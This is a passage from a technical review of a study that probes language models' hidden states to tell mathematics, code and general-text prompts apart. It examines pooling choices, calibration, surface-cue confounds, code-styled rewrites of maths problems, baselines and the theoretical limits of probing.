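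When test prompts resemble the training prompts, averaging over tokens is usually slightly more accurate than using the last token. It leads in six of the seven models on the subfields, by 1 to 5 points, and in all seven on programming languages, by 0.3 to 1.6 points. With Qwen3-32B, averaging removed nearly all the errors on programming languages, cutting the share of mislabelled programs from about 1.6% to about 0.03%. Averaging may help here because programs in many languages end with the same closing brace, while the keywords that identify a language are spread through the text.

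### Prompts that mix code and mathematics

For prompts that contain both code and mathematics, an intermediate probability would be more useful than a confident label. To test this, Chen and colleagues joined code and mathematics samples so that mathematics made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the prompt, with either one first. One prompt has a Swift function that calculates a width, followed by a mathematics problem. Ideally, a method's probability for mathematics would equal the fraction of mathematics in the prompt.

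To get probabilities on a common scale, they divided the difference between each method's mathematics and code scores by a number called the temperature and applied the logistic function. They chose the temperature that brought the probabilities closest to the true fractions. The table gives the remaining root-mean-square error, so lower is better:

| Model | Order | NormStat | VecStat | Avg-MLP | Tail-MLP |
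|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Code first | 0.254 | 0.129 | 0.238 | 0.204 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Mathematics first | 0.253 | 0.100 | 0.141 | 0.279 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Code first | 0.251 | 0.137 | 0.224 | 0.182 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Mathematics first | 0.242 | 0.118 | 0.109 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Code first | 0.221 | 0.122 | 0.245 | 0.241 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Mathematics first | 0.210 | 0.086 | 0.176 | 0.269 |
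| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Code first | 0.249 | 0.240 | 0.243 | 0.291 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Mathematics first | 0.246 | 0.234 | 0.171 | 0.286 |

A method that always output 0.5 would be off by 0.5, 0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.5 on the five mixtures, for an error of 0.354. Everything in the table has a lower error, but this is weak evidence that a method works. A high enough temperature moves any method's outputs to roughly 0.5, so fitting the temperature makes a score much worse than 0.354 nearly impossible.

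A stricter baseline is a classifier that assigns probability 1 to whichever domain makes up most of the prompt and outputs 0.5 for an even mixture. It gives the same output for a prompt with 75% mathematics as for one with 100%, and its error is 0.158. VecStat has a lower error than this baseline in three of the four models. Avg-MLP does only in the two Llama models and only when the mathematics comes first, and Tail-MLP never does. So for prompts of this kind, neither trained probe gives a probability that an operator could trust as stated.

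Chen and colleagues describe Tail-MLP as the method most sensitive to order, which would make sense for a probe that reads only the end of the prompt. Their error figures don't bear this out. Reversing the order changes Avg-MLP's error by 0.07 to 0.12 and Tail-MLP's by 0.005 to 0.10, and the change is larger for Avg-MLP in every model. (Tail-MLP's predictions could still change more than its error does, if it is wrong in opposite directions in the two orders.)

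An average doesn't depend on the order of the vectors in it, so the order effect in Avg-MLP probably comes from the vectors themselves. When code comes first, attention carries information about it into the vectors of the mathematics tokens that follow, so the average contains more information about code than code's share of the tokens would suggest.

### How pooling compares in other studies

*POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering 19 pooling methods on three frozen models with 7 to 9 billion weights each. Probes had to detect 17 properties, including academic tone, toxicity, hedging and code documentation, in passages mostly of 300 to 500 tokens. Scores are given as AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random passage with the property above a random passage without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

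Two other studies go beyond frozen models. In *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings*, Roth, Rappensperger and colleagues (2025) used small language models to produce embeddings, single vectors that represent whole texts. They tested the models first frozen and then fine-tuned. In *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026) classified patents with Llama-3.2-3B. They left the original weights unchanged but trained small adapter modules inside the model together with the classifier. The adapters change the hidden states, so that model was not frozen by the definition used here.

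| Study | Was the model frozen? | Task and measure | Average | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal | Yes | 17 text properties, AUROC | 0.770 | 0.764 |
| Roth and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B | Yes | Classification, accuracy | 72.5% | 68.1% |
| The same, with a prompt around the text | Yes | Classification, accuracy | 73.0% | 70.3% |
| The same, with the prompt and fine-tuning | No | Classification, accuracy | 74.2% | 75.4% |
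| Yousefiramandi and Cooney | No | Patents, one of 5 classes, F1 | 0.864 | 0.853 |
| Yousefiramandi and Cooney | No | Patents, any of 14 categories, F1 | 0.851 | 0.866 |

(F1 is a score between 0 and 1 that penalises both missed labels and false ones.)

Averaging the hidden states across tokens works better than using only the last token's when the model is frozen, but not when the model is fine-tuned. This is probably because a frozen model's last vector is suited to predicting the next token, whereas fine-tuning can make that vector hold the information used for classification.

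The effect is stronger in Roth and colleagues' results on clustering, where the task is to group similar texts without labels. With frozen Llama-3.2-1B, the average scored 45.8% and the last token 33.2%. When they placed each text inside the sentence 'This sentence: "[X]" belongs to the following cluster:', the last token's score rose to 46.8% without any training. The last token in this sentence is the same colon for every text, so any differences between its vectors must come from earlier tokens through attention. The next token should name a cluster, so predicting it requires the kind of information that clustering needs. When they put an instruction before the text instead, the last token scored 32.8%.

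On Qwen3-8B, the same wording raised the last token's score from 26.7% to 44.1%, well above the 35.4% for the average. On the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, the gain was less than 2 points. A similar addition might help a domain probe, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

Agarwal's result calls for caution despite the size of the benchmark. Averaging leads the last token by only 0.006 overall, and the last token is ahead on Llama-3.1-8B but behind on the other two models. Averaging ranks about six places higher among the 19 methods, but Agarwal's significance test requires a gap of about eight. The last token does rank significantly below the overall winner, which scored 0.780.

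As published, the winning method divides a passage into four equal parts, averages each part and then averages the four results. This is almost the same as plain averaging. In a passage of 301 tokens, no token's weight changes by more than about 3%, so the method's 0.01 advantage is hard to explain. Two other methods are both defined as the first token's vector, yet they scored 0.50 and 0.66. Some of the code probably differs from the published definitions, so small differences in the benchmark are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

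A single token chosen at random scored 0.765, about the same as the last token and only 0.005 below averaging all the tokens. If the tokens carried independent information, averaging several hundred would score far higher than using one. Unless this method also departs from its definition, the result is direct evidence that the tokens in a passage mostly carry the same information.

Code documentation, the property closest to the domains in this report, is one of the easiest in the benchmark, with an AUROC of 0.948. But its positive passages came from a collection of Python code and its negative ones from Reddit, so a probe could score well by telling the two sources apart. For the five hardest properties, such as hedging and causation, the negative passages are edited versions of text from the same sources as the positive ones, and the probes did no better than chance. Pooling matters most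 for six properties of intermediate difficulty, including toxicity and sentiment, where the winning method beat the last token by 0.04 to 0.11.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the last token with max pooling, which keeps the largest value of each coordinate over all tokens. In all three of their frozen models, the last token better separated true from false answers and positive from negative reviews. This doesn't show whether the last token beats averaging, because max pooling was also weak for Agarwal (0.748) and for Yousefiramandi and Cooney.

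Meyoyan and Del Corro let the probe learn how much weight each token should have. Their simpler version gives token i a weight proportional to

exp(tanh(w · hᵢ))

where w is a list of trainable numbers. The tanh function keeps its output between −1 and 1, so no token can have more than about 7.4 times the weight of another, and the result is still a kind of average. They do the same across layers, so the probe draws on every token at every layer. A second version replaces this formula with a small attention mechanism of its own.

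On ToxicChat, a set of user prompts labelled for toxicity, fixed pooling with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached an F1 of 73.5%, the simple weighting 80.5% and the attention version 84.5%. When Meyoyan and Del Corro trained on a different safety dataset and tested on ToxicChat, the scores were 53.3%, 64.8% and 72.9%. The gap between fixed pooling and the attention version grew from 11 points to nearly 20. As in the MATH500 results, a fixed average did badly on a new dataset. Their comparison did not include the last token alone, so we can't tell whether it would have closed the gap.

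### Can one very long vector spoil the average?

In many language models the first token's vector is much longer than the others, so it could outweigh them in an average of raw vectors. It also contains almost no useful information, because the first position can't receive anything from later tokens. If every prompt opens with the same start marker, its vector is the same every time. Agarwal's probes on the first token alone scored 0.502, which is chance. Yousefiramandi and Cooney had a similar failure when they put a trainable token in front of the text and classified from its vector, with an F1 of 0.30 on one patent task and zero on the other.

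Suppose this constant vector is c. The average of a prompt with T tokens is then

z = c/T + (h₂ + … + h_T)/T

If c has length 50 and the other vectors have length 1, c contributes 5 to the average of a ten-token prompt, and the other nine tokens together contribute at most 0.9. In a 500-token prompt, the contribution of c falls to 0.1. The distortion therefore depends on prompt length, and a probe could even use it to predict that length. A trained probe can learn to ignore the direction of c, but the distortion directly affects methods that compare the angles between averages.

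Agarwal's benchmark offers some evidence that the problem is small. One of the 19 methods scales every token's vector to length 1 before averaging, so longer vectors don't count for more. It scored 0.769, against 0.770 for the plain average, and the two differed by at most 0.002 on each of the three models. However, most of the passages had at least 300 tokens, and the distortion would be largest in short prompts.

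Rescaling the input vectors mostly protects Chen and colleagues' results from this problem. When averaging raw hidden states of short prompts, it is better to drop the first token or rescale the vectors.

### Which layer to read

Chen and colleagues' trained probes read the output of the last block, which leads directly to the scores for the next token. Information about the domain is useful there only if it helps predict that token, so a middle layer could plausibly represent the domain more clearly. But layers only add to the vectors, so what the middle layers contain doesn't necessarily disappear by the end.

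Measurements on properties other than prompt domain suggest that the choice of layer matters little over a wide range of depths. Sadeghi and Becker decided in advance to read three frozen models, each with 8 to 12 billion weights, at 44% of their depth. They then compared ten depths in each model on truthfulness, sentiment and whether the model could reach a correct answer. In every model, the AUROC at the chosen layer, averaged over the three properties, was within 0.004 of the best layer's. A middle layer was about as good as any, although this alone doesn't establish that the last layer was worse.

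The best layer depends on the model. Agarwal compared three layers per model and kept the one where plain averaging worked best: the last layer in Llama-3.1-8B, a layer two-thirds of the way through Gemma-2-9B, and one halfway through Mistral-7B. The last layer of Mistral-7B was not among the three compared.

Agarwal also concludes that the ranking of pooling methods hardly depends on the layer, because scores at different layers have a rank correlation of 0.96 to 0.99. But that correlation is calculated across every combination of property and method. Some properties are easy at every layer and others hard, which would produce a high correlation even if the order of the pooling methods changed.

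Meyoyan and Del Corro argue for combining layers. Their simpler probe gave above-average weight to layers 17 to 28 of 28 on prompts it classified as toxic. On harmless prompts it classified correctly, it gave the most weight to the last two layers and some to the initial token vectors. They take this as evidence that information about safety is spread over many layers. But the probe's formula guarantees part of that result, because it limits the ratio between any two weights to 7.4. With 29 sets of vectors, no layer can receive more than 21% of the weight, even if it contains everything the probe needs.

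The only evidence on depth for general text, mathematics and code comes from the training-free methods. Chen and colleagues varied the number of layers that VecStat and NormStat use on Qwen3-1.7B. This hardly affected VecStat's accuracy but did affect NormStat's on some datasets. Both methods were competitive with only the first 12 of 28 layers. An operator could therefore stop after layer 12 and choose a model. This would avoid more than half of the prefill computation, but only when a different model answers the prompt.

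That result comes from one small model and concerns the average over the first 12 layers, not layer 12 alone. It also may not hold for trained probes, which Chen and colleagues never attached to an earlier layer. Training Avg-MLP and Tail-MLP at several depths and testing them on MATH500 would show whether averaging generally fails on that dataset or only does so at the last block.

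## Could the probe be reading surface features of the text?

Surface features could explain much of the probes' accuracy. In the training data that Chen and colleagues used, each domain comes from a single dataset with its own layout, so a probe can score close to 100% on similar prompts by recognising the layout. Their tests on unfamiliar prompts suggest that probes on averaged vectors depend heavily on surface features. When GPT-4o rewrote competition mathematics problems to include a few programming terms, the average accuracy of Avg-MLP fell from 71% to 17%. Tail-MLP held up better on the same problems, though possibly because of how the rewritten problems end.

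### One dataset per label

Prompts with the same training label resemble one another, and differ from the rest, in several ways that have little to do with their subject:

| Label | Form of the training prompts | Usual ending | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| General text | History questions with answer options | An answer option | Ordinary punctuation |
| Mathematics | Word problems in plain English | A question asking for a number | Numerals and ordinary punctuation |
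| Code | Finished programs | A line of code or a closing bracket | Many brackets, operators and indents |

The prompts probably differ in length too, since many of the history questions quote a passage from a historical document, while a GSM8K problem is usually a few sentences long. The code training examples are the least like what a user would type, because they are programs without any accompanying request.

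A crude rule could sort nearly all of these prompts: those with a list of answer options are general text, those without options that end with a question are mathematics, and the rest are code. The rule requires no knowledge of the subjects. It would also do well on HumanEval, whose prompts have no answer options and end with the description of a function. HumanEval prompts also share keywords, brackets and indentation with the code prompts used in training. Surface cues could therefore produce the probes' near-perfect scores on HumanEval, which had seemed the best evidence that the probes learned something general about code.

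The general-text questions have answer options even in the test set, so a probe that had learned to detect answer options would score the same on them as one that had learned to detect general text. But in use, the first probe might label a multiple-choice algebra question as general text, and its label for a news article would be unpredictable.

### Which cue could explain the errors on MATH500?

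MATH500 is also labeled mathematics but is laid out differently from GSM8K, and the averaging probes made many more errors on it than the last-token probes did. Its problems use LaTeX, a typesetting language in which a fraction or a square root is written as a command with a backslash and braces. Some problems also contain drawing instructions. One trigonometry problem in the dataset's preview on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data, asks for the length of one side of a triangle. It has two short sentences followed by ten lines of Asymptote, a programming language for diagrams. Those lines declare variables, assign coordinates and call functions named draw and label, and each ends with a semicolon.

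In the training data, text like this appeared almost exclusively under the code label, so the averaging probes most likely erred by labelling symbol-heavy problems as code. This is an inference, because Chen and colleagues report only how many problems each probe labelled correctly, without a confusion matrix showing how often each wrong label came up. The probes may have labelled some of the problems as general text instead.

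Other cues fit the errors less well. Answer options are a poor fit because neither GSM8K nor MATH500 has them. Length may matter a little, since the problems run from 20 to about 1,730 characters in Hugging Face's listing, and an average over a handful of tokens is unreliable. But length doesn't explain well why Avg-MLP on Qwen3-1.7B-Base got more than half of the problems wrong. The final character has too little weight in an average to matter much.

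Anyone with the individual predictions could easily test whether symbols cause the errors by sorting the 500 problems by their share of backslashes, braces and dollar signs. If symbols are the cause, the errors should cluster at one end of the list, and the probe should misclassify problems with Asymptote code most often.

When prompted for a label, the larger models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, correctly classified 98.3% and 99.6% of MATH500, while Avg-MLP on the same models' vectors reached 79.3% and 77.3%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the probe, because the prompt mentions equations and formulas as examples of mathematics, whereas the probe had only GSM8K to learn from. This suggests the choice of training data is at least part of the problem.

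### Mathematics rewritten to look like code

Chen and colleagues also tested the effect of surface cues directly. They had GPT-4o rewrite the MATH500 problems to look like programming questions, at three levels of disguise. They told it to preserve every fact, number and equation, so that the answer and the reasoning needed to reach it would stay the same.

At the easy level, the rewrite keeps the original sentences, names one programming language, mentions a function called solve or compute, and adds two to five words such as "return" or "parameter". At the medium level, it opens with the first line of a Python function and then describes the problem in prose. At the hard level, it turns the problem into a bug report. Suppose the original problem is "What is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 126?" Invented examples that follow the three templates would be:

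| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Easy | A Python function solve() takes the inputs 84 and 126 and finds their greatest common divisor. What value should the function return? |
| Medium | def common(a, b): The two given numbers are 84 and 126, and the quantity wanted is their greatest common divisor. What value should the function return? |
| Hard | Issue: common() gives a wrong result. CONTEXT: The function finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. REPRO: common(a=84, b=126)? EXPECTED: The correct divisor. Reviewer: We should settle this before the next release. |

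The correct label is mathematics throughout. The table gives the percentage of rewritten problems that each two-layer probe labelled correctly, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Easy, Avg-MLP | Easy, Tail-MLP | Medium, Avg-MLP | Medium, Tail-MLP | Hard, Avg-MLP | Hard, Tail-MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.07 | 95.73 | 14.80 | 86.80 | 0.47 | 6.87 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 24.60 | 72.20 | 19.13 | 31.27 | 0.87 | 0.20 |
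| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 2.60 | 69.73 | 0.87 | 40.73 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 21.07 | 89.13 | 12.07 | 54.87 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-4B | 18.47 | 60.73 | 10.27 | 8.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.67 | 36.67 | 4.20 | 1.47 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.73 | 61.60 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

Avg-MLP's results on the easy level are the most telling. The rewrite barely changes the mathematics and lengthens the text by at most 50%, yet the probe mislabels at least 73% of the problems on every model. If the probe had learned to recognise mathematics in any sense that matters to an operator, it should not fail so badly because a problem mentions a function and a programming language.

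Simple arithmetic shows how a few words could do this. Suppose that a problem has 60 tokens whose scores favour mathematics over code by 0.2 on average, and that the rewrite adds 15 tokens that favour code by 1. For a linear probe, the new average is

(60 × 0.2 − 15 × 1) / 75 = −0.04

and the label changes to code. Many MATH500 problems were probably close to the boundary already, so a small push would be enough. Attention can add to the effect, because a programming term near the start of the prompt changes the vectors of the tokens that follow it.

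Tail-MLP does better than Avg-MLP on the easy level in every model, averaging 69% against 17%, but its results vary a lot between runs. On Qwen3-8B, its mean on the easy level is 36.67%, with a standard deviation of 31.67 points. On Llama-3.2-1B, its mean of 6.87% on the hard level is consistent with one run scoring about 21% and two scoring zero.

Chen and colleagues checked the order of difficulty of the three levels by asking two OpenAI models to label the problems. GPT-5 labeled 98%, 98% and 64% of them correctly at the three levels, and the smaller GPT-5-Nano 93%, 64% and 34%. The first two levels are fair tests, since GPT-5 could still identify nearly all of the problems as mathematics.

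A score near zero on the hard level is weaker evidence against a probe than a low score on the easy level, because it is less clear that the hard problems should be labelled mathematics. The paper describes these rewritten problems as recognisable to human readers but reports no test with human readers. Someone who received a bug report about a faulty function could reasonably call it a programming matter, and more than a third of the rewritten problems did not get the mathematics label from GPT-5. Chen and colleagues describe the problems as a controlled stress test and do not present them as typical of attacks or failures in real use.

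### Are training-free methods more robust?

Chen and colleagues conclude from this experiment that their training-free methods, VecStat and NormStat, are generally more robust than trained probes. This holds against Avg-MLP in every case except the divergence version of VecStat on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, where both VecStat and Avg-MLP score below 3%.

The comparison with Tail-MLP is much less favourable. The next table gives the best training-free score for each model, and how far Tail-MLP was ahead of it or behind it in percentage points. (VecStat here is the version that compares angles.)

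| Model | Easy, best training-free | Tail-MLP's lead | Medium, best training-free | Tail-MLP's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 87.60 (NormStat) | +8.1 | 59.20 (NormStat) | +27.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 97.60 (NormStat) | −25.4 | 85.13 (NormStat) | −53.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 15.53 (VecStat) | +54.2 | 8.13 (VecStat) | +32.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.27 (VecStat) | +7.9 | 63.60 (VecStat) | −8.7 |
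| Qwen3-4B | 79.47 (VecStat) | −18.7 | 55.80 (VecStat) | −47.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.60 (VecStat) | −41.9 | 54.80 (VecStat) | −53.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 92.33 (NormStat) | −30.7 | 80.67 (NormStat) | −79.7 |

Tail-MLP beats every training-free method on the easy level in three of the seven models, and on the medium level in two. On Llama-3.2-1B it beats them on both levels, scoring 95.73% on easy and 86.80% on medium. The claim about training is therefore too strong in general, though it holds for the three largest models, where Tail-MLP almost completely fails on the medium level. The table also favors the training-free methods because it reports the best of three variants, chosen after the results are known, and the best variant changes from model to model.

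NormStat's score on the rewrites is also hard to interpret, because every rewritten problem has the same correct label and a method can score well by rarely answering "code". On Qwen3-32B, NormStat labelled 80.67% of the medium rewrites as mathematics, but it recognised only 24.59% of the HumanEval exercises as code. Those exercises are laid out much like the medium rewrites, with a function's opening line followed by a description in English. NormStat may simply be insensitive to function headers, whether the problem is mathematics or programming.

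A better measure is the average of the accuracies on HumanEval and the medium rewrites. A classifier that gives every prompt with a function header the same label, whether code or mathematics, scores 50%.

| Model | NormStat | VecStat (angle) | Avg-MLP | Tail-MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 75.0 | 65.9 | 57.4 | 93.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 75.2 | 77.9 | 59.4 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 42.1 | 53.8 | 50.3 | 62.6 |
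| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.9 | 81.2 | 55.9 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.0 | 76.1 | 55.1 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.7 | 75.3 | 51.9 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.6 | 64.3 | 50.2 | 50.5 |

VecStat beats Tail-MLP on five of the seven models in this comparison. NormStat's apparent robustness on Qwen3-32B mostly disappears. Both trained probes score close to 50% on the three largest models, as one would expect if they labelled anything with a function header as code.

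It still isn't clear that VecStat does better because it skips training. Chen and colleagues suggest that a trained probe learns a boundary from the token vectors of its training data, and that coding vocabulary moves a problem across it. But that vocabulary also shifts the averages that VecStat compares. VecStat's access to the earlier layers could also matter more than the lack of training. Pooling has a large effect too, since Avg-MLP and Tail-MLP differ only in pooling and their average scores on the easy level are 52 points apart.

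The paper also attributes better robustness to post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions, because most methods did far worse on Qwen3-1.7B-Base than on Qwen3-1.7B. Results from the two Llama models only partly support this. The training-free methods did better on the post-trained Llama model, but Tail-MLP's accuracy was 24 points lower on the easy level and 56 points lower on the medium level.

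### Is Tail-MLP responding to how a prompt ends?

The templates for the easy and medium levels both require the rewritten problem to end with a question about what the function should return. GSM8K problems also end with a question about a value, and the finished programs in the training data never do. The hard template instead requires a one-sentence reviewer's comment at the end. Tail-MLP classifies a prompt from its last token alone, so its scores might depend more on how the prompt ends than on whether the probe can identify the domain of a disguised problem.

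The results for Llama-3.2-1B fit this explanation very well. Tail-MLP's accuracy is high on the two levels where prompts end by asking for a value, but collapses on the level where they don't. The explanation would also account for Tail-MLP's large lead over Avg-MLP on the easy level, since averaging over the whole prompt gives a closing question little weight.

The probe is probably not just detecting a question mark, because many of the original MATH500 problems end in other ways. The first problem in Hugging Face's listing is an instruction to convert a point to polar coordinates, and it ends with a formula. The trigonometry problem mentioned earlier ends with the marker that closes the Asymptote code. Yet Tail-MLP labelled 495 of the 500 originals correctly in every run on both Qwen3-1.7B models. If the ending matters, the relevant feature must be broader, such as whether the model predicts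 that a worked answer will come next. That would still be a cue about the form of the prompt.

Even the broader version can't explain every result. On Qwen3-32B, Tail-MLP's accuracy drops from 61.60% on the easy rewrites to 0.93% on the medium ones, although both end with the same kind of request. Something earlier in the prompt, presumably the function header, must be affecting the last token through attention and changing the label. The averaging methods also fail on the hard rewrites, though none of them depends much on the final sentence. That failure has several possible causes, because the hard rewrites differ from the others in many ways, including headings, length and an example function call.

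Swapping the endings would show how much they matter. An experimenter would add "What value should the function return?" to the end of each hard rewrite and the reviewer's comment to the end of each easy and medium one, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. If Tail-MLP relies on the ending, its accuracy should rise on the hard rewrites and fall on the others. Avg-MLP is a useful comparison because a 12-token sentence added to a 200-token prompt makes up less than 6% of the average.

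The same question could go at the end of ordinary Magicoder programs. If Tail-MLP then labels the programs as mathematics, it is relying on the ending even when the rest of the prompt is clearly code. A third variant would add one fixed, neutral sentence to the end of every prompt in training and testing. All prompts would then have the same last token, and Tail-MLP could separate them only by using information that attention had carried forward from earlier tokens.

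### Classifiers that work from the text alone

If a classifier with no access to a large model's hidden states does as well as a probe, the probe's accuracy is weak evidence that the hidden states contain anything special. The only such comparison in the paper is with RoBERTa, the small language encoder that Chen and colleagues trained on the same labelled texts. (All figures are percentages.)

| Test | RoBERTa | Avg-MLP, range over seven models | Tail-MLP, range over seven models |
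|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 100.00 | 78.09–100.00 | 99.39–100.00 |
| HumanEval | 100.00 | 99.59–100.00 | 84.55–100.00 |
| MATH500 | 42.33 | 40.60–86.87 | 81.20–99.00 |
| MATH500, easy rewrite | 10.60 | 2.60–27.07 | 36.67–95.73 |
| MATH500, medium rewrite | 5.60 | 0.40–19.13 | 0.93–86.80 |

RoBERTa also fails on MATH500 without access to the large models' vectors, which suggests that the training data causes both its failure and the averaging probe's. The features that distinguish word problems from programs and history questions in these datasets seem to be unreliable for identifying competition problems.

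On MATH500, Tail-MLP beats RoBERTa for all seven models and Avg-MLP does for six, but the use of hidden states may not be the only reason. Training adjusted all of RoBERTa's weights, whereas each probe trained only a small classifier, so RoBERTa had more freedom to adapt to the peculiarities of its training set. RoBERTa also learned mostly from ordinary English, so it may handle LaTeX badly. A probe on frozen RoBERTa vectors would have been a closer comparison.

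RoBERTa is not a surface baseline either. It has its own attention layers and takes context into account, so its 100% on GSM8K does not prove that surface cues are enough. A stricter control would count words and symbols and ignore their order. Chen and colleagues report no word-count baseline, which is a significant omission, because it is cheap to run and would probably do very well on their familiar prompts. (A control with random labels, which the next section discusses, answers a different question.)

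*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studied a related task, detecting harmful prompts. It found that classifiers based on word counts performed nearly as well as probes on data similar to their training data, and that the probes did much worse on new datasets.

The nearest thing to a word-count baseline for mathematics and code comes from Fanì and Ersoy (2026), in *IR3DE*. Their router uses only token embeddings, the starting vectors that a model looks up before its first layer. A token has the same embedding wherever it appears, so these vectors contain no information about context. The router fits a linear classifier to individual tokens, giving each one the label of the text it came from. It has an exact solution,

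W = (EᵀE + λI)⁻¹ EᵀY

where E has one row per token embedding, Y has the matching labels, I is the identity matrix and λ limits the size of the weights. A word such as "the" occurs in every domain and so gets nearly equal probabilities. The router therefore lets only the most confident tokens vote on the label, ten of them in the experiment described here.

One of their variants averages the embeddings first, and this is a word-count classifier in all but name. If token v has embedding eᵥ and appears nᵥ times in a prompt of T tokens, the prompt's scores are

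Σ (nᵥ / T) eᵥW

which depends only on how often each token appears.

Fanì and Ersoy tested the router on four specialised models with 3 billion weights each, for mathematics, code, multilingual questions and instruction following. They measured the chosen models' performance as a percentage of the matching specialist's performance on its own domain. The voting router averaged 98.4% and the averaging variant 96.0%, against 69.8% for a random choice. These percentages measure task performance, not classification accuracy. The average also overstates how well the router chooses, because all four specialists scored above 95% on the multilingual questions, so almost any choice would have scored well there. Fanì and Ersoy tried nine different numbers of voting tokens, and 98.4% is the best result.

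The GSM8K figure does allow a rough estimate of accuracy on mathematics prompts. The voting router scored 98.4% on GSM8K, where the best of the other three specialists managed 28.9%. If a is the share of problems that went to the mathematics model, and the rest went to that next-best specialist, then

98.4 = 100a + 28.9(1 − a)

which makes a about 98%. This assumes that the misdirected problems were of ordinary difficulty and ignores the randomness in the models' answers. Even so, it seems that individual words are enough to identify nearly all GSM8K problems among these four domains, with no transformer layers at all.

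HumanEval looks harder for this approach. The voting router scored 94.5%, but the averaging variant scored 85.6%, barely above the 83.8% from choosing at random. These figures are imprecise because there are only 164 exercises, but they suggest that word counts may be less reliable when a coding prompt is mostly English. Chen and colleagues' probes recognised almost all of the same exercises, but their training data and labels were different, so the results are not directly comparable. A word-count classifier trained on the same data as the probes might match them.

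Some evidence also suggests that the layers add useful information. *Decomposing Evolutionary Mixture-of-LoRA Architectures* (Kumaresan, 2026) reports that a probe on a small model, with about 150 million weights, found roughly 20 times more "cross-domain signal" in averaged final hidden states than in averaged token embeddings. The domains were biology, code, general text and science. The paper doesn't define the measure, and a stronger signal need not mean a more accurate classifier if the weaker one already separates the domains. The same system made better predictions after its router was switched from embeddings to hidden states, but Kumaresan changed the router's design at the same time and didn't test the two changes separately.

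### A fair test

A test that could rule out surface cues would start with several datasets for each label. Mathematics might include word problems, LaTeX competition problems and proofs. Code might include complete programs, function headers and configuration files, and general text might include news articles, letters, recipes and multiple-choice history questions. Layout would then vary within each label, so a probe could not identify the label by recognising one layout. Each label should also have the same number of training prompts.

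Next, the experimenter would match the prompts on the cues that are easiest to exploit by cutting them to similar lengths, removing answer options or adding them in all three domains, and balancing the endings. Symbols are harder to match because brackets and operators are part of what makes code look like code, so it would be better to include awkward cases on purpose, such as mathematics with a lot of notation and code with long English comments.

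The most important step is to train the probe on all but one dataset, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for every dataset. A word-count classifier, an embedding-only classifier and a frozen text encoder should be trained and tested the same way. The probe's lead over the word-count classifier on held-out datasets would then measure how much the hidden states add. A confusion matrix for each dataset would show whether the probe classifies LaTeX problems as code.

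Such a test needs many datasets, because thousands of prompts from one source still amount to a single example of unfamiliar material. The calculation used earlier for prompts applies here too. If a probe passes on all n held-out datasets, the failure rate that remains compatible with this result is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

if the datasets are like a random sample of the material the probe will face. Five successes leave room for failure on 45% of datasets, and twenty on 14%. Chen and colleagues had one unfamiliar dataset for mathematics, one for code and none for general text.

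## What can probe accuracy establish in principle?

High accuracy on new prompts shows that a fairly simple rule can recover a prompt's domain from the model's vectors. It doesn't show that the model computed the domain, because the text already contained that information. Accuracy on the training prompts shows much less, because a linear probe on Qwen3-8B has enough weights to fit almost any two-way labelling of the prompts that Chen and colleagues trained on, even a random one. Chen and colleagues report none of the several controls that researchers have developed for this problem.

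### The text already contains the label

A frozen model computes its hidden states from the prompt by a fixed procedure. If x is the prompt, h its hidden states and Y the domain label, then

I(h; Y) ≤ I(x; Y)

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This is the data-processing inequality. No computation on the prompt can add information about the label that the prompt lacked. Pooling is one more computation, so it can only preserve information or lose it.

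*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) takes the argument further for BERT, an older language encoder. Two different sentences practically never produce the same vectors, so one could in principle recover a sentence from its vectors. If we ignore rounding, the vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about any property of the text as the text does. The same argument applies to most networks with random weights. Asking whether the hidden states contain the domain is therefore not very interesting, because they do whenever a reader could identify it from the prompt.

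The amount of information is also small. With 4% of the training prompts labelled general text and 48% each labelled mathematics and code, the label has an entropy of 1.2 bits, and no vector can provide more than that. A probe gives a lower bound on what the pooled vector z provides:

I(z; Y) ≥ H(Y) − average loss in bits

If the domain labels have 1.2 bits of entropy and a probe's average loss on new prompts is 0.05 bits, the vectors provide at least 1.15 bits of information about the domain. A high loss doesn't show that the vectors lack this information, because the probe may have failed to extract it.

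Vectors with the same information can differ in how easily a probe can extract it. Suppose a vector has two coordinates, each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is "code" when exactly one of them is 1. The vector determines the label, but the linear probe with the lowest cross-entropy loss gives each label a probability of 50% on every example. If a later layer adds a third coordinate that is 1 when exactly one of the first two is 1, the vector contains no new information, but a linear probe can now label every example correctly.

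Usable information is a measure that captures this difference. For a family of probes V, it is

I_V(z → Y) = H(Y) − lowest average loss that any probe in V can reach

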